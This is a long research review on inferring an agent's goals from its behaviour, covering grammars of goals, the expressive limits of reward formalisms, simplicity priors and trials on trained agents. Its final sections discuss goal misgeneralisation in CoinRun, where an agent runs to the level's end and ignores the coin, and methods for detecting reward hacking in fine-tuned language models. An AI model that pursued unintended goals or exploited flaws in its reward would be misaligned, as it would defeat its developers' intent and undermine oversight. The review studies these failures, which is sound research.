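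The language model's trouble with unnamed functions suggests that length isn't all that matters. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) makes the same point about software, where the shortest code can be unreadable. The paper instead scores a library by the probability a language model assigns to the rewritten programs when given the library.

### Whether anyone reuses the library

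A system that learns a library can solve more problems without any of the improvement coming from reuse. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examines two systems that use language models to solve mathematics problems. One of them, LEGO-Prover, had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, small proved results meant for use in later proofs. Of these, 1,233 reached the part of the system that writes the final proofs, and only one appeared word for word in a second solution. When the researchers stopped the system from sharing anything between problems, it solved only one problem fewer, though they could afford to test just 12.

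The other system, TroVE, learned 15 functions and reused them successfully three times in 3,201 questions. A version without reuse did better on three of the four subjects tested. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues attribute the original gains to retrying failed attempts and taking majority votes. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), concluded that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to be useful elsewhere.

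The choice of problems may be partly responsible. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied, and that standard software already covered what they had in common. Chip designers, by contrast, draw the same constructions repeatedly. Chu and colleagues built their library from hand-drawn layouts. In layouts they had not used to build it, learned functions made up 53 to 66 per cent of the calls.

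The goals that people invent seem to lie somewhere in between. In Davidson and colleagues' bedroom games, names for the few common structures would quickly save more space than their definitions take up. But half of the structures appeared only once, and naming a structure that is used once saves no space, because the definition is as long as the expression it replaces.

A library also has to suit goals that the observer hasn't met yet. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns from simple shapes, and let them save any intermediate result as a "helper" to reuse. In one series, each pattern extended an earlier one. People's most popular helpers were about as useful as those chosen by a program that compresses past solutions, and both were close to the best possible. In the other series, groups of four patterns shared a component that never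 appeared as a pattern of its own. Here people's helpers compressed the whole series, including patterns still to come, better than the program's did. The comparison pools the helpers that people saved most often, which removes individual mistakes, and the researchers haven't yet built a program that forecasts tasks in this way. Still, the result shows a weakness in compressing only past solutions. If the robots seen so far all deliver coffee, this method produces building blocks for deliveries, which help little when the next robots patrol.

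### Libraries of goals

There seems to be very little work on learning a library from goals inferred from behaviour. The nearest examples either start from stated goals or learn from rewards. Sapora and colleagues prompt GRACE to include reusable functions in its reward code, but their experiments don't measure how much the functions help.

Memery and Subr build a library of 12 event detectors for each physics environment. A detector scores well if it gives similar annotations to trajectories that look alike and if it adds something to the detectors already in the library. Success on the physics tasks generally rose with the number of detectors, but levelled off at about ten detectors in the hardest environment. The detectors don't transfer between environments. The goals come from sentences such as "pot the green ball into the top-right pocket".

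In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let one reward machine call another, so that a machine for fetching coffee could be a step in several delivery tasks. They learned these hierarchies from an agent's own traces, including in some cases where learning the equivalent single machine was not feasible.

DreamCoder can check a program by running it on its examples, but an observer who applied the full loop to behaviour couldn't check an inferred goal this way. Suppose several robots want to visit the machine and the office in any order, and the observer wrongly infers "machine, then office" for three of them. Compression then creates P, which makes the prior strongly favour the ordered goal for the next robot, so that robot's trips are more likely to be misread too. Grand and colleagues rebuild their library from the original vocabulary in every round,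 which removes names that are no longer useful, but this wouldn't remove P because the mistaken goals would still use it. The observer would have to score the earlier robots' actions again under a prior without P.

### Reordering a grammar and enlarging it

Adding P to the office grammar doesn't let it express any new goals. Replacing each P(x, y) in an expression with F(x ∧ F y) gives an expression in the original grammar with the same meaning on every trace. The same holds for a whole library in which each definition uses only the original symbols and earlier names, because an observer can expand the latest name first and work backwards. Ellis and colleagues make the same point about DreamCoder, whose programs "could in principle be written in the starting language".

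The argument fails if a definition may refer to itself. Let E stand for "the robot is at the machine on an even number of the remaining steps, counting this one". An observer could define it as

E = (c ∧ X ¬E) ∨ (¬c ∧ ¬X ¬E)

E requires an odd number of visits in the later steps if the robot is at the machine now, and an even number otherwise. If there are no later steps, the number of visits is zero, which is even. E is either true or false on every finite trace, but substituting its definition for E never ends, because the definition itself contains E. LTLf can't express an even number of visits, so allowing such definitions adds a stronger operator to the grammar. A new atom also enlarges the grammar. For example, adding w ("the supervisor is watching") separated two trips that had the same trace without it.

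| Change to the office grammar | New goals it can express | What happens to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Name P for F(x ∧ F y) | None | Ordered goals come sooner, most others later |
| Atom w | "No decorations while the supervisor is watching" | Every long goal comes later |
| Definitions that refer to themselves | "An even number of visits" | The observer also has to search for definitions |

Reordering matters a great deal to an observer with limited time. An observer who can check a million expressions reaches the robot's intended goal only if the grammar includes P. But if the goal depends on the supervisor, the observer will never reach it by checking more expressions or adding more names.

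Whether an addition is a new name for a combination of existing pieces or a new atom depends on the starting vocabulary. A detector for "the ball bounces off a cushion" is a name if the grammar already includes the simulator's raw positions and speeds, but a new atom if the grammar has only "the ball is in the pocket".

### Can anyone learn a concept they can't already express?

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher behind the "language of thought", argued from 1975 onwards that people are in the same position as an observer with a fixed grammar. Carey (2014) quotes a version of the argument by another philosopher, Georges Rey, which runs as follows:

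1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can express those hypotheses only by combining concepts that the learner already has.
3. The concepts behind simple words, those with no meaningful parts, are not combinations of other concepts.
4. So to learn such a concept, a learner would have to confirm a hypothesis that already contains it. Nobody can learn these concepts, and they must be innate.

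Fodor accepted the conclusion for almost every simple word, including "carburettor". He allowed that people might acquire a concept without learning it, for instance through surgery or a blow to the head. Similarly, an author who adds a new atom to a grammar by hand extends the grammar without any learning.

In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) disputes the second premise. Carey argues that children can acquire concepts they couldn't previously express, through a process called Quinian bootstrapping. A child first learns "one, two, three, four" as a string of sounds. The child then works out what the first few words mean, one at a time, and eventually notices that moving to the next word goes with adding one object, which gives the whole list meaning. In *Innate and Learned*, Rey replies that the child must already understand this analogy between words and objects to use it.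 Endless other rules would fit the few numbers the child has seen, so the child can choose this one only if they can already express it.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman turned the counting example into a Bayesian computer model in 2012. Their learner begins with simple operations on small sets, the order of the number words, and recursion, the ability to define something in terms of itself. With little data, it prefers short rules that cover only the first few numbers, but with more data it jumps to a general rule for counting. The jump resembles the one that Carey describes, but it also supports Rey, since the learner had recursion from the start. The general rule was always in its grammar but was too long for the learner to prefer until it had more data.

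Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, reject the third premise. They argue that concepts have internal structure, as in an older model of word learning in which "x lifts y" is CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)). "Lift" would then be a named combination, as P is. They agree with Fodor that learning can't add expressive power, and compare the mind to Python, in which no program can make the language itself more powerful. But they think people probably have no such power left to gain, because human thought can already represent anything that a computer could compute. Learning instead changes how much a person can express with limited memory and time. This reply doesn't help the office grammar, which lacks much of that expressive power.

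Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, separates a learner's latent hypothesis space, which contains everything it could represent, from its explicit space, which contains the hypotheses it has actually formed and can test. Similarly, a typewriter with endless paper could produce *The Tempest* but never a painting by Vermeer, so the play is in its latent space and the painting isn't. Typing the play makes it explicit, and people can then read it, edit it or burn it. Learning moves hypotheses from the latent space to the explicit one. On this view Fodor's point is "true but trivial", because every learner has a latent space that it can't leave. The point is less trivial for an observer trying to infer an agent's goals, because somebody chose the observer's latent space and may have left out the agent's actual goal.

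Perfors adds that it doesn't help to imagine a process that enlarges the latent space. If the process follows rules, those rules define a larger space that contains everything it could add, and the learner had that space from the start. Otherwise, its additions are random. The same argument applies to systems that learn atoms, so a vision-language model can add an atom to a grammar only for something it could already describe.

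## What the grammar cannot express and what that does to the inference

The appeal of a grammar over a hand-written list is that nobody has to think of the agent's goal beforehand. The argument behind this runs as follows:

1. The observer generates every expression in the grammar up to size n.
2. The agent's goal has an expression in the grammar of size n or less.
3. So the agent's goal is on the observer's list.

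The argument is valid, and an observer can make the first premise true by using enough computation. The amount needed depends on the vocabulary. The office grammar has 19.5 million expressions up to size 9, the size of the robot's intended goal. At ten milliseconds each, scoring them all would take a little over two days per observed action. With twelve atoms instead of three, there are 2.3 billion expressions, and scoring them would take about nine months. An observer who adds symbols to make the second premise more likely to be true therefore needs more computation to make the first one true.

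The second premise is a claim about the agent, and nothing in the grammar shows whether it is true. It fails if the goal depends on something that no atom describes, because every expression gives the same value to trips with the same trace. Naming combinations of existing atoms doesn't help because, as Fodor argued about learners, it adds no expressive power. The premise can also fail when every atom is present but the operators are too weak to combine them into the goal.

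### A ladder of notations

LTLf cannot express "visit the coffee machine an even number of times". Suppose the robot is at the machine on every step of its trip. A formula for "even" would have to change its value with every extra step, but a formula that contains X ("next") m times has the same value on all such trips longer than m steps. For example, X c is false on a trip of one step and true on every longer one. F, G and U depend only on whether smaller formulas hold at various steps, and the values of those formulas stop changing on long trips.

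According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), temporal logic with "until" and its past-tense counterpart "since" defines exactly the star-free languages, a limit logicians found decades ago. These are the patterns that can be written without the star, the symbol for "repeat any number of times". An even number of visits needs the star, because it is a pair of visits repeated any number of times. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes LDLf, an extension of LTLf that adds such patterns and so has the full power of regular expressions.

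A reward machine with two nodes can also track whether a count is even, but no finite machine can check that the robot has delivered as many coffees as it collected if there is no limit on that number. If a machine has n nodes, at least two of the n + 1 counts from 0 to n must lead to the same node. If those counts are 3 and 7, for example, the machine gives the same reward after three deliveries in both cases, although the robot has delivered everything only in the first.

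In a real office this limit may never matter, because eleven nodes are enough to check up to ten coffees. But the right machine is hard to find, because four labels and two reward values allow about 10⁵⁹ tables with eleven nodes, whereas a program needs only a counter.

Two extensions of reward machines provide the missing memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a pile of symbols where the machine can reach only the top one. The machine adds a symbol for each collection and removes one for each delivery, so an empty pile means the counts match. One stack cannot check that three counts match, because comparing deliveries with collections uses up the pile. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters instead, and a machine with at least two counters can compute anything a computer can. However, an agent that has to learn from the reward can then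 need much more computation, according to *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*.

| Notation | A goal it can express | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| LTLf formula | Machine, then office | An even number of visits to the machine |
| Reward machine | An even number of visits | As many deliveries as collections, without limit |
| Reward machine with a stack | As many deliveries as collections | Equal numbers of collections, deliveries and returned cups |
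| Reward machine with two or more counters, or a program | Equal numbers of all three | Deliver the coffee on at least half of all trips |

The last goal in the table is easy to compute, but a program that scores one trip at a time can't express it, because the goal concerns the robot's chances.

### Goals that no single reward expresses

Most inverse reinforcement learning uses an ordinary reward that depends only on the current step, which is less expressive than any of these notations. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that such a reward cannot capture every task, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories.

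Suppose a robot shuttles between two rooms, each with a left door and a right door that lead to the other room. Its task is to use a different door in each room, so it can go left in the first and right in the second, or the reverse. A reward that makes both of these policies optimal makes both doors optimal in each room, so using the left door in both rooms is also optimal, although the task forbids it. For a similar reason, a reward cannot express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

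Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets could not be captured by any reward, and the share that could be captured fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A linear program can decide in polynomial time whether a suitable reward exists, and find one if it does.

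The limit applies to rewards that depend only on the environment's own state. If the state also records which door the robot used last, an ordinary reward is enough, and a reward machine supplies this kind of memory. The other counterexample matters even less to an observer because, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out, its two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches.

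Memory of past states does not remove every limit. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study three kinds of goal that ordinary rewards mostly can't express. One is risk aversion. Suppose the stairs always earn the office robot 5 points, and a faulty lift earns 11 points half the time and nothing otherwise. The lift averages 5.5 points, but a cautious robot might value a total by its square root, which gives 2.24 for the stairs and an average of 1.66 for the lift. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount rate is at least 0.5, two rewards rank all trajectories alike only if one total is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no reward's total can equal the square root of another reward's total. An observer who assumes an ordinary reward might conclude that this robot dislikes lifts, and would then wrongly predict that it will still take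 the stairs after an engineer repairs the lift.

A second kind of goal concerns what the agent could do, such as "always be able to get back to the charger". Temporal logic can't express this directly either, because a formula describes only what happens on a trip. On one map, an author can define an atom r that is true on every square from which the charger is reachable, and write G r. If someone then installs a one-way door, the list of squares is wrong. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that every goal of this kind has an equivalent reward in each environment, but no single reward is equivalent in all of them unless the goal's dependence on what is possible is trivial.

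The third kind combines several rewards. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can do this only as a weighted sum, which excludes strict priorities. Suppose the robot first minimises its chance of breaking a decoration and considers speed only to break ties. Ranking its policies by one number would require a separate interval of scores for each possible chance of breakage, so that policies with the same chance could be ranked by speed. The intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. This is impossible because there are more possible chances than fractions.

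*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and proves, for each of the 289 ordered pairs, whether the first can express every ranking of policies that the second can. The ladder in the table above doesn't carry over to this setting, in which trips never end and the agent may act at random. For example, the formula G ¬d means "never step on a decoration". A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of a misstep at every step will eventually step on one, so it satisfies the formula with probability 0, while a robot that never slips satisfies it with probability 1. Reward machines can't reproduce that jump, because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected discounted reward only slightly. Reward machines can also express some rankings that formulas can't. A formula is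 either true or false, so in an environment without randomness it can't put three policies that never act at random in strict order.

Subramani and colleagues also show that no function that scores single trajectories can express the objective "reach this outcome with at least a given probability, and beyond that don't care". Any such function that rewards the outcome also rewards making it more likely.

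These comparisons overstate the problem for an observer in one respect, because they require the right ranking of all policies, while an observer sees only what the agent does. Some of the inexpressible goals also violate standard axioms of rational choice, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether those goals are reasonable. But seeing only behaviour can hide the problem from the observer. Skalse and Abate note that some ordinary reward makes any given policy optimal, provided the policy isn't random and depends only on the current state. An observer who allows any ordinary reward will therefore find one that fits a cautious robot, a robot with strict priorities or a robot that keeps its way back to the charger open.

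### A confident answer from an incomplete list

Therefore, neither a good fit to the behaviour nor a confident posterior is evidence that the right goal is on the list. In the calculation that introduced inverse planning, two steps to the left favoured goal A over goal B by 55 to 1. Suppose A is the office, three steps to the agent's left along a corridor, and B is the mail room, three steps to its right. The agent wants to stand at a window one step short of the office, but the grammar has no atom for the window. The agent takes two steps left and stops. With β = 1, an observer who began with even odds gives "office" a probability of 0.98, the same as if the agent had wanted the office.

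Watching the agent stand at the window doesn't correct the mistake. If it can step left, step right or stand still, standing still leaves it one step further from each room than a step toward that room would. The probability of standing still is 0.245 under both goals, so the odds stay at 55 to 1 however long the agent remains there.

The probability of the whole recording shows that something is wrong. An agent that moved at random would stand still a third of the time, and from the fifth step at the window onwards, the recording is more probable under random movement than under "office". Bobu and colleagues' confidence measure, which estimates β along with the goal, relies on this kind of evidence. They suggest that when β is low for every candidate, a robot could stop and ask, or ignore a correction it can't explain.

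The warning can fail if the grammar is large. A grammar with atoms for the two rooms, o and m, also generates G ¬(o ∨ m), "stay out of both rooms". Under that goal, every move along the corridor is equally good but entering the office is ruled out, so an agent at the window stands still half the time. From the second step at the window, this goal makes the recording more probable than "office" does, and it always makes it more probable than random movement does. The observer would become increasingly confident that the agent avoids rooms. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can explain a missing goal fairly well with the goals it has, and more easily when its hypothesis space is more expressive. They think only much more varied input can solve the problem, since each piece may fit some hypothesis, but eventually no hypothesis fits them all.

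A missing operator has the same effect. Suppose a robot's goal is to visit the coffee machine an even number of times, and an observer using LTLf, which cannot express "even", sees ten trips with two visits each. F(c ∧ X F c), "at least two visits", fits every trip. If something then sends the robot to the machine a third time, the observer expects no more visits, but the robot will go back for a fourth.

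Asking the agent questions helps only if the questions concern the missing part. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm learns a person's preferences from demonstrations and then checks which features the person taught badly. It discards what the demonstrations implied about those features, shows the person pairs of movements that differ in them, and explains what it is unsure about. In simulation, this starting point beat standard preference learning by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. But Merker and colleagues assume a given list of candidate features. Their robot can detect that it has learned too little about the distance to a person because that distance is on the list. When it explains a question, it also assumes that the answer depends only on the features it named. If the person chose a movement because it was quieter,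 the robot would attribute the choice to one of the named features.

### Putting every program on the list

An observer could try to satisfy the second premise by using a general programming language as the grammar, since it can express every goal that a computer can evaluate from a recording. The standard way to weight these goals comes from algorithmic information theory. The Kolmogorov complexity K(g) of a goal g is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it, and the universal prior gives g a weight of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵍ⁾. This is the length prior, except that it uses the length of the goal's shortest description in the whole language instead of the size of one expression.

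Nobody can compute this prior exactly because, as *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* notes, K can only be approximated from above. A researcher can run all programs in parallel and lower the estimate whenever a shorter one produces g. But some short programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them, so the researcher can never be sure the current estimate is final.

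The prior also depends on the language. Any general language can run programs from any other through a translator, so switching languages changes K by at most the translator's length. This is often tolerable for prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a guarantee for predicting any computable sequence of zeros and ones, such as an agent's steps left and right. The sequence's complexity bounds the total number of wrong predictions, so a different language adds at most a fixed number of errors to the bound.

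The constant can greatly affect goal inference. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, two observers who use different languages may disagree by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ about a goal's prior probability. In the corridor, each step left provides about 2.9 bits of evidence for "office" over "mail room", so it could take nearly 350 such steps to overcome a difference that large. If two goals lead to the same behaviour, observing more of it never changes their relative probability, which then depends permanently on the choice of language.

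Researchers have not found a neutral language. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) traces how different authors have chosen their reference machine. One proposal is to accept only machines that a reference machine can imitate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that somebody must still choose that reference machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that an unlucky choice makes AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a universal prior, misbehave drastically.

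### Simplicity and the agent's mistakes

Behaviour depends on how an agent plans as well as on what it wants, so even an observer with unlimited computation and a sensible language has to work out the agent's planning too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and the planner p is a function that turns any reward into a policy, with the agent's biases and errors built in. They assume the observer already knows the agent's policy π in every state, so more observations can't help. The observer then has to find which pairs satisfy p(R) = π.

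Any reward is compatible with the agent's policy π, because a planner could ignore the reward and always return π. An assistant trying to serve the agent therefore cannot rule out any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

Preferring simple pairs is the natural remedy, but it brings in pairs like these, illustrated with the office robot:

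| Planner | Reward | The robot according to this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows π | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and follows a routine |
| Takes the best immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Enjoys each step it happens to take |
| Takes the worst immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, otherwise 0 | Hates each step and always chooses badly |
| The true planner with its reward negated | The true reward negated | Wants to avoid delivering coffee, and fails with great efficiency |

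A short program can build each of the first three pairs by running the simplest pair that produces π to obtain the policy, then wrapping the result. In any language that can do this briefly, these three pairs are therefore within a few bits of the shortest possible. The fourth pair is the true one with two minus signs added, so its complexity is almost the same.

The second half of the argument, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than these, is a conjecture with informal support. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to treat that effect as a bias and a taste for better chocolate as a preference, and it has to separate bias from preference in every other choice too. A program that only reproduces the choices doesn't need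 this information. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and with the order of questions, which suggests that they depend on a good deal of extra detail.

One reply is that the reasonable pair might itself be the shortest program for the behaviour. A person's choices may be complicated because a complicated mind with real goals produces them, in which case no shorter description exists. The wrapped pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one, and under a prior of 2⁻ᴷ a difference of ten bits makes the shorter pair about 1,000 times more probable. So the conjecture could be false, but the reply gives no reason to expect the shortest program to divide neatly into a goal and a planner. It also does little about the fourth pair, which differs in length from the reasonable pair by only a few bits. Which of the two is shorter depends on how the language writes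 a minus sign, and no behaviour could change which one the prior favours.

A second reply is that, by the same reasoning, physicists could not find the laws of nature. They too could describe any history of the world with trivial laws, such as "whatever happens, happens", plus a complete list of events. The comparison is imperfect because physicists can be content with whatever description predicts best, whereas all the pairs in the table predict the same behaviour in every situation. The differences between the pairs matter only to someone who wants to help the agent or predict what it would do if it stopped making mistakes.

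Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a goal and what counts as an error, and that observation cannot supply them. They believe that people share such assumptions, since people often agree about what others want. The Boltzmann rule in inverse planning is one such assumption. It assumes that agents usually move efficiently towards their goals, which rules out the robot that hates delivering coffee but misleads the observer whenever the agent errs in some other way.

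*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the result and looks for the missing information in tasks whose rewards are known. It trains a model on behaviour from those tasks to map behaviour directly to rewards. For instance, someone could send the office robot on fifty errands with known goals and learn how its detours and slips relate to each goal before trying to infer an unknown one. These examples replace an assumption about how the robot plans, but the method depends on the robot making the same kinds of mistake on the unknown errand. Somebody also has to choose the fifty errands, and if none involves standing at a window, the observer has little reason to consider that goal.

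## Trials on trained AI systems

Most of the agents in the experiments so far were people, planning algorithms or scripted bots, including the experts from which GRACE learned its grid-world rewards. A trained neural network is a harder and more useful case. Its trainers choose the reward, but the trained policy may earn a lot of it while pursuing some other goal. Only a few researchers have treated a trained network as the observed agent, and most of them tried to describe its behaviour instead of its goal.

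### Formulas for trained policies

The nearest thing to a search of a goal grammar for a trained network's goal comes from Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their candidates all have the form F(φ) ∧ G(ψ), where φ and ψ combine atoms using "and", "or" and "not". The search runs as follows:

1. Pick a random formula of this form.
2. For each formula that differs from it in one respect, such as one negation, train new networks to satisfy that formula.
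3. Compare the new networks' action probabilities with the observed network's in a sample of states. States in which the observed network strongly prefers one action count for more.
4. Move to the closest match, and repeat until no neighbouring formula matches better.

This is inverse planning with training runs in place of a planner, so it doesn't favour a formula merely for being easy to satisfy.

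In a simulated game of capture-the-flag, four atoms gave 640 candidates. The list included the correct objective, because the researchers had trained the observed network on one of the candidates, which was to reach the red flag while the red agent was away from the blue one and never to meet the red agent outside blue territory. The form is also narrow. It has a single F around a condition on one state, so it cannot express "machine, then office", or even "both places in any order", and every candidate has to mention every atom. The method also needs the network itself, not just recordings of its behaviour.

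*A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents* (Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues, 2022) studies a network trained on a combat task in the video game StarCraft II, where the main objective is to destroy an enemy command centre. The researchers described 1,000 episodes with 51 hand-written features, such as whether enemy units stand between the agent's units and the centre. With these features as atoms, the number of office-grammar expressions would eventually multiply by about 29 for each extra node. The researchers found that searching for whole strategies was infeasible, so they filled in two templates, "in this condition, take this action" and "take this action until this goal holds". They scored the results against a random agent using Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' 2017 formula.

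The network destroyed the command centre in 13 per cent of episodes, compared with 4 per cent for a random agent and 52 per cent for a hand-written expert. In one cluster of 158 episodes, the formulas described a sensible plan to capture a building that supplies aircraft and then attack the centre from the air. That plan worked 70 per cent of the time. In the largest cluster, of 535 episodes, the units usually went for a secondary building and then wandered about, avoiding the enemy. The templates count any condition the agent brings about as a "goal", so they can't show whether the network had learned to pursue that building for its own sake or as a step towards the command centre. Sequeira and colleagues say they were looking for strategies, not the agent's overall goal.

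Other studies look for formulas that separate one set of trajectories from another. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, train a network to distinguish 500 trajectories of a trained robot policy from 500 random walks. The network's weights encode a formula, again with one F part and one G part. On three simulated tasks, its formulas were shorter and more consistent than those of earlier methods, with no loss of accuracy. But like GRACE's perfect scores, this accuracy shows only how the policy differs from the negative examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2021) contrasts each of four learned strategies for a pushing robot with the other three. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) separates desirable learned strategies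 from undesirable ones.

No study seems to have searched a goal grammar for the goal of a trained network when the researchers didn't already know the answer.

### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known failure in the video game CoinRun shows what a search through an agent's possible goals would involve. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its trainers didn't intend.

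The rival goals need three atoms: k (touching the coin), w (at the end wall) and e (as far right as the level goes). Touching the coin ends the level. If the coin's spot beside the wall counts as one place, every successful training trace has the form

{}, {}, …, {}, {k, w, e}

and every failed one consists of empty sets. The three atoms have the same value at every step, so replacing one with another in any formula leaves its value unchanged on every trajectory that the training levels allow. More levels of the same kind would not help. A test level can separate the goals if the coin sits on a platform off the main route and the agent can walk through the end wall.

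| Goal | Formula | Where the agent ends up in training | Where it ends up on the test level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | F k | Right-hand end | On the platform |
| Stop at the end wall | F G w | Right-hand end | At the wall |
| Go as far right as possible | F G e | Right-hand end | Beyond the wall |

F w would be too weak for the second goal, because an agent that runs through the wall satisfies it in passing.

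Langosco and colleagues ran a version of the wall test. The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time, which fits the goal of moving as far right as possible. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. An observer would therefore infer one goal from the agent's actions and another from the critic's estimates.

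The coin has to be off the route because an agent can otherwise hit it by accident. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The gap may exist only because the standard agent is better at avoiding monsters and lava. If an agent with no interest in coins collects 55.5 per cent of them, each coin collected favours F k by at most 1.8 to 1.

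The grammar contains the rivals only if its author includes w and e, although neither appears in the trainers' reward. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how easily an author could leave out the right atoms. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. A grammar with separate atoms for "yellow" and "line" contains both rival goals, reaching something yellow and reaching a line, but a grammar with only the atom "at the yellow line" contains neither.

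They also ran a Bayesian goal inference on computer-generated paths rather than on trained networks. On a 20 × 20 grid, the candidates were "reach this square" for every accessible square, "reach the marked goal", and policies with no goal. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

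#### Preventing the failure

Training on levels that separate the goals can prevent the failure. When 2 per cent of Langosco and colleagues' training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20 per cent of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But in mazes, agents trained with cheese at varying spots near one corner still headed for the corner unless the range of spots was quite large.

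*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few separating levels may not be enough. Standard training maximises average reward. If only one level in 1,000 separates the coin from the right-hand end, an agent that ignores the coin loses about a thousandth of its reward, so a policy with the wrong goal is almost optimal. The paper proposes minimising the largest expected regret, which is the shortfall from the best achievable reward. An agent that ignores the coin then does badly however rare the separating levels are, and the paper proves that this training is robust to the failure in its setting. The training still needs levels that separate the goals, and an observer with a grammar could find them by searching for distinguishing traces.

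### Language models fine-tuned on a reward

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model fitted to people's preferences scores the answers. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested whether an observer can recover such a reward. They fine-tuned two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, so they knew the true reward. They then fitted

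R(o) = w · h(o) + b

where h(o) is the list of numbers by which the base model represents the output o. The fitting looked for values of w and b that gave non-toxic text higher scores than toxic text. The candidates thus came from a learned function, a weighted sum like the ones that Bobu and colleagues used for a robot arm.

The recovered rewards classified 84.15 and 88.52 per cent of test sentences correctly. Fine-tuning with them worked about as well as with the original reward. In the smaller model, it cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent under the original reward.

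This is weak evidence that the method can discover a goal, because the researchers used toxicity to sort the examples. An observer who didn't know the goal wouldn't have known which texts to put on each side. The weights also apply to the model's internal numbers, so reading them doesn't give a goal in words. Sixty rounds of fitting produced sixty different rewards. Several did about equally well, although some mainly punished toxicity and others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a practitioner can choose among the rewards, but the results don't show which one the model was trained on.

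*IR$^3$* (2026) removes the need to sort examples. For each prompt, the method mixes one response from the fine-tuned model with several from the original model, and trains a reward to pick out the fine-tuned one:

P(response i is the fine-tuned one) = exp R(i) / Σ exp R(j)

The reward then measures how much more probable fine-tuning made each response, so it also reflects the side effects of fine-tuning. If fine-tuning also made answers longer, the reward favors longer answers. This helps the method serve its purpose of detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. But the reward also resembles one of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate explanations, in which an agent enjoys doing whatever it does.

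Both methods rely on assumptions about how the model chooses its outputs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning as unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Short principles in plain words

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for readable candidates. The evidence is a set of comparisons in which somebody preferred one response to another, so the observed agent is the person or model that made those choices. The method has five steps:

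1. A language model reads the comparisons and proposes principles that might explain them.
2. The program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one from each group.
4. It tests how well each principle predicts the recorded preferences.
5. It keeps the principles that do well in the tests.

The best list of at most n principles is the one that lets a language model reproduce the largest share of the original choices.

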